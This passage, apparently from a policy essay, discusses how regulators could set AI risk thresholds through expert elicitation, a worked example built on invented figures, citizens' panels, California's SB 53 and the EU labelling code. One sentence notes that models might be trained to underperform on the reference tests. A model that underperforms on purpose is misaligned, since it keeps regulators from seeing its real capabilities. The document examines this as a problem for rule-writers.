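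Outsiders have also lost the chance to comment on drafts. Since August 2026, the public, downstream companies and whistleblowers have had new channels for complaints and disclosures. These could give the Office facts that providers withhold, as the outside researchers did with the RubyGems incident. But people can use a complaint channel to report that a company broke a rule, not to argue about what the rule should mean before the Office decides.

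The loss may be tolerable for questions such as how a company should organise its risk management or what a useful incident report contains, because the Office can learn from other industries and correct its mistakes. It is harder to accept for the limits themselves, such as Tarn's threshold for cyberattacks, where the Office's better knowledge of the model settles only part of the question.

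## Which drafting methods could make wide consultation yield exact obligations?

A limit such as Tarn's depends on how much yearly risk of a serious cyberattack people should tolerate and how much risk a model with a given test score creates. A consultation could separate these two judgements.

### Setting the tolerable harm separately

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that someone, ideally a regulator, first define an acceptable level of risk. This risk threshold would then "help set" the capability thresholds that companies compare with their test results, but would not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of the AI experts in one survey agreed that third parties, rather than the companies, should set the limits.

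After a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Britain's safety regulator published a document in 1988 on how much risk was tolerable. It set the upper limit on the yearly chance of death at about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public and about 1 in 1,000 for a worker. The regulator chose the numbers, but people could argue about them without understanding reactor design, and engineers could work out whether a design met them.

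The separation is never complete, because experts who decide how to treat a doubtful study are also deciding how cautious to be. The tolerance also needs careful wording. If a rule allows each model a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and ten such models are on the market, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is nearly 10%.

### Asking experts for probabilities

The best-known way to get the factual half is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts separately estimate a probability and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds. Three rounds usually take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A US study of five nuclear plants took several hundred experts and multiple years.

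The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their differences and estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that they need not agree or even change their minds, because the organisers combine the final numbers mathematically. So no expert can hold up the result by refusing to compromise, as a participant in a standards committee can.

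In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol on one step of a cyberattack. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of producing working malware without AI. They then showed the experts five increasingly difficult security puzzles and asked how the chance would change if the group had a model that could solve each one. For models that could solve the hardest puzzles, the estimates rose to between 40% and 65%.

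The pilot's problems were also informative. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those because they had misunderstood what they were asked. The experts worked in two groups, whose views diverged. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that puzzles were too tidy to resemble real attacks, much as Tarn argued about its simulated networks. An experiment measuring how much a model helps people with realistic tasks might settle that disagreement, whereas more puzzles would not.

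Detailed risk estimates take too much work to collect from every stakeholder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 estimates from each of nine experts for a single ransomware scenario. At that rate, a code with four compulsory risks and five scenarios for each would require 1,000 estimates per expert. Larger panels can answer broader questions. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. But these estimates aren't tied to a test, so a rule-writer can't use them to set a test limit.

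A thousand participants could still contribute to a small panel's work by proposing scenarios, nominating experts, submitting evidence and challenging the panel's published reasons.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Experts give a range for each answer, and those whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they claimed, without being uselessly wide, count for more in the final estimate. Reviews of past studies, several by Cooke himself, generally find that this performs better than a simple average. Critics have questioned how much of the advantage remains on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

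Few suitable practice questions exist for AI, but two studies of biological risk come close to what a rule-writer needs. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of specialists on a particular virology test. In another scenario, the median was 1.25% without extra safeguards and 0.4% with two of them. Estimates like these could support an if-then rule, since they link a test result to a level of risk and show how much safeguards might reduce it.

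Most participants expected no model to match the specialists on that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Their forecast was far off, but a rule that applies whenever a model reaches the score doesn't depend on predicting the date. The conditional estimate could still be sound, though nobody can check it directly.

In the institute's next study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts that could be checked. They asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5% did, a slightly smaller share than in the group without AI. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists did worst, with 40%.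 The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely on subject specialists alone.

Parry and colleagues also compared the risk estimates of the 15 most accurate forecasters with everyone else's, an approach close to Cooke's. Before seeing the trial's results, the most accurate forecasters put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, against 0.3% for the full group. Estimates varied far more within the group, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after participants saw the results, but they also saw each other's forecasts, so some may have adjusted their estimates to be closer to the others'.

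Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel in the Delphi procedure with language models playing five different experts. The leading models' predictions of how well AI agents had done on security tests were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The AI panels agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, and differed most where both were least certain. Such panels could help drafters find ambiguous questions and update old estimates cheaply. It would be unwise to let them set a legal limit alone, partly because companies that the limit would bind make many of the best models.

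### A worked threshold

Suppose the drafters want to set a score limit for the test on simulated company networks that the invented providers Halden and Tarn ran. They ask five experts to estimate the yearly probability that a model with a given score, released without special safeguards, would contribute to an attack causing over €1 billion in damage. All the numbers here are invented.

| Expert | Model breaks into 20% of networks | 40% of networks | 60% of networks |
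|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| D | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| E | 0.6% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

A public body has already decided to tolerate a yearly risk of 1% from each model. As a safety margin, the drafters assume that the true risk could be twice the estimate, so the average estimate must stay below 0.5%. The average estimate is 0.2% at a score of 20% and 0.6% at a score of 40%. If risk rises evenly between those scores, it reaches 0.5% three-quarters of the way between them, so the threshold is a score of 35%.

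The obligation could then read: "A signatory will not release a model that breaks into 35% or more of the reference networks, under the test conditions in the annex, unless the signatory shows that its safeguards keep the yearly risk below 0.5%." Halden's and Tarn's models both scored 40%, so they would need those safeguards.

Changing one choice at a time shows what the 35% depends on.

| Change | New threshold |
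|---|---|
| Tolerate 2% a year instead of 1% | 50% |
| Tolerate 0.5% a year | About 23% |
| Remove the safety margin | 50% |
| Drop expert E | 50% |
| Drop expert A | About 31% |
| Use the median expert instead of the average | 48% |
| Use the median and drop expert E | About 53% |

Dropping one worried expert, E, has the same effect as doubling the risk the public must bear. Anyone who chooses the panel can therefore change the rule without changing the tolerance. A larger panel would help, and so would fixing the membership and the way of combining estimates before anyone gives a number. Using the median would make the result less sensitive to a single person, but it would also largely discard E's warning, which may be right. Cooke's method would give E more weight only if E had done well on the practice questions.

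This makes comments much easier to use. A hospital association could argue that 1% is too high, and a security company could show that E was based on networks with no defenders. Each objection would concern one input, and anyone could recalculate the threshold.

The method would fail for a risk that experts barely understand, such as loss of control. If their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, the threshold would mostly reflect how the drafters combined them. A precise score would then imply more knowledge than the experts have, and a duty to run certain tests and let outsiders examine the results would be better. Companies might also train models to do badly on the reference networks, so the drafters would have to replace these regularly and keep some secret.

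### What a citizens' panel could decide

The worked example leaves open who should choose the 1%. Elected representatives have the best claim, and a citizens' panel could advise them. Organisers select the panel's members at random, usually adjusting for age, sex, education and region. They hear from specialists and opposing groups, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations.

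Britain has used this approach for medical spending. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's public health service on treatments, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The institute asked the council about values, such as whether severe illness should count for more when money is short. Specialists still assessed whether each drug worked.

A panel on AI could answer the same kind of question. It could decide whether cutting the yearly chance of a billion-euro attack from 2% to 1% is worth delaying a useful model by three months, and whether the limit should be stricter if the victims would be hospital patients who never chose to use the model. But its members could not say whether simulated networks resemble real ones, or how many hours testers need.

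The main difficulty is that people may give much the same answer for small probabilities as different as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Organisers would need to compare the figures with familiar risks and check whether rewording the question changes the answer. Organisers could also steer panel members through their choice of speakers. Governments can ignore even a good panel. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them.

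It is unclear whether any panel has set a numerical tolerance for a catastrophic AI risk. Companies have done little to supply one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators on acceptable risk because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted either.

### A reason for every change

Better estimates would do little for trust if numbers still changed between drafts without explanation. The drafters could publish a table of every substantive change, showing the old text, the new text, who asked for the change and why the drafters agreed. They would also label each reason as new evidence, a legal limit, cost or a different view of acceptable risk. For the EU code, one row would have explained why the common risk scale was dropped.

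The IPCC answers each review comment. Explaining each change to the text instead would leave less room for information capture, because a company with 40 objections to one sentence would still get only one explanation. But the drafters should also explain why they refused well-supported proposals.

Publishing drafters' reasons would make capture easier to detect, because researchers could compare the stated reasons with the evidence the drafters had at the time. It won't prevent capture, because drafters can invent respectable reasons afterwards.

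### California's expert report and SB 53

California instead used a small group of experts, followed by ordinary legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

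*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarised the criticisms it received and listed the main changes to each chapter, which is more than the EU chairs published. It left out commenters' names for privacy and didn't link particular comments to particular changes. Readers can learn, for example, that commenters disagreed about compute thresholds and that the final text more strongly criticised relying on thresholds alone, but not whose arguments led to that change.

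The experts endorsed no bill, but in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he had used their recommendations to expand SB 53, which became law on 29 September. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains many exact numbers.

| Matter | What the statute fixes | What it leaves open |
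|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training with more than 10^26 operations | – |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | – |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | How probable the harm must be, beyond "foreseeable and material" |
| Dangerous capabilities | The developer must describe its thresholds | Where the thresholds lie |
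| Safeguards | The developer must describe its approach | Which safeguards are enough |
| Outside evaluators | The developer must describe its approach and how far they were involved | Whether to use any |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | – |
| Changes to the safety framework | Publication with a justification within 30 days | What justifies a change |
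| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | The amount in each case |

SB 53's exact provisions mostly concern scope and deadlines, as do those of the EU code, which lets developers set their own risk tiers. Unlike the code, SB 53 puts a number on harm, but the number gives only a severity, and a risk threshold also needs a probability. The law uses the number to determine which dangers a developer has to write about, and doesn't forbid releasing a model that exceeds it. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has the same incentive as Tarn to set loose limits.

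The experts did not supply the thresholds that determine which developers are covered. They had warned against using training computation alone and against ordinary measures of company size, but legislators used computation alone for the basic duties and added revenue for the full ones. Legislators followed the experts' reasoning more closely in the rules for revising those definitions. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can know it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it, which are much the same three points the report had recommended weighing.

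Politics explains other numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. But lowering the harm threshold from more than 100 people to 50 made the bill cover more incidents.

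The committee was unusually frank in its list, which makes the dilution easy to see. But "opposition concerns" doesn't explain why $500 million was better than $300 million. A small expert group could give quick, clear advice, though it had no control over the bargaining that followed.

California is now reconsidering how much to leave to companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as letting developers design their own practices while the government checks them. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, a state report prepared with advice from four experts recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor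 of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators agree, they will have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before a model is too dangerous to release, a question SB 53 left open.

### The EU's code on labelling AI content

The EU has since reused its drafting method for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines. The article also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts.

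The content labelling code followed the same basic process as the general-purpose code, but with two working groups instead of four, six expert authors instead of thirteen (CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*), and two public drafts instead of three. The final text appeared on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Companies therefore had 53 days before the duties applied, compared with 23 for the general-purpose code.

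Two changes to the process answered earlier complaints. The European Commission published a list of the working groups' participants, and it says that it invited all participants and observers to the technical workshops, whereas model providers had separate workshops for the earlier code. It is unclear whether providers also had private meetings this time, or whether the chairs explained their changes better than before.

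By 31 July 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The first list of signatories to the general-purpose code had about two dozen companies.

These totals are weak evidence of which process worked better, because the codes apply to very different groups. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, while almost any business can publish an AI-generated picture. The labelling code's signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann. The labelling code has probably attracted a much smaller share of the organisations it could apply to than the general-purpose code has.

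Meta is a better comparison because it refused to sign the general-purpose code but signed the labelling code. A likely reason is that labelling is a simpler subject. A company can add a label without delaying a model for months of testing, and an outsider can often check the result by looking at the picture. The Act had already settled the main value judgement by requiring disclosure, so the drafters mostly had to decide how companies should disclose. They still faced hard technical questions, such as how well a hidden mark should survive editing, but they didn't have to decide how many deaths or how much damage the public should risk.

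Companies that don't sign may have to justify their methods separately to market surveillance authorities in different countries, whereas the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The wider audience, the simpler subject and this incentive to sign explain the number of signatures better than the modest changes in procedure do.
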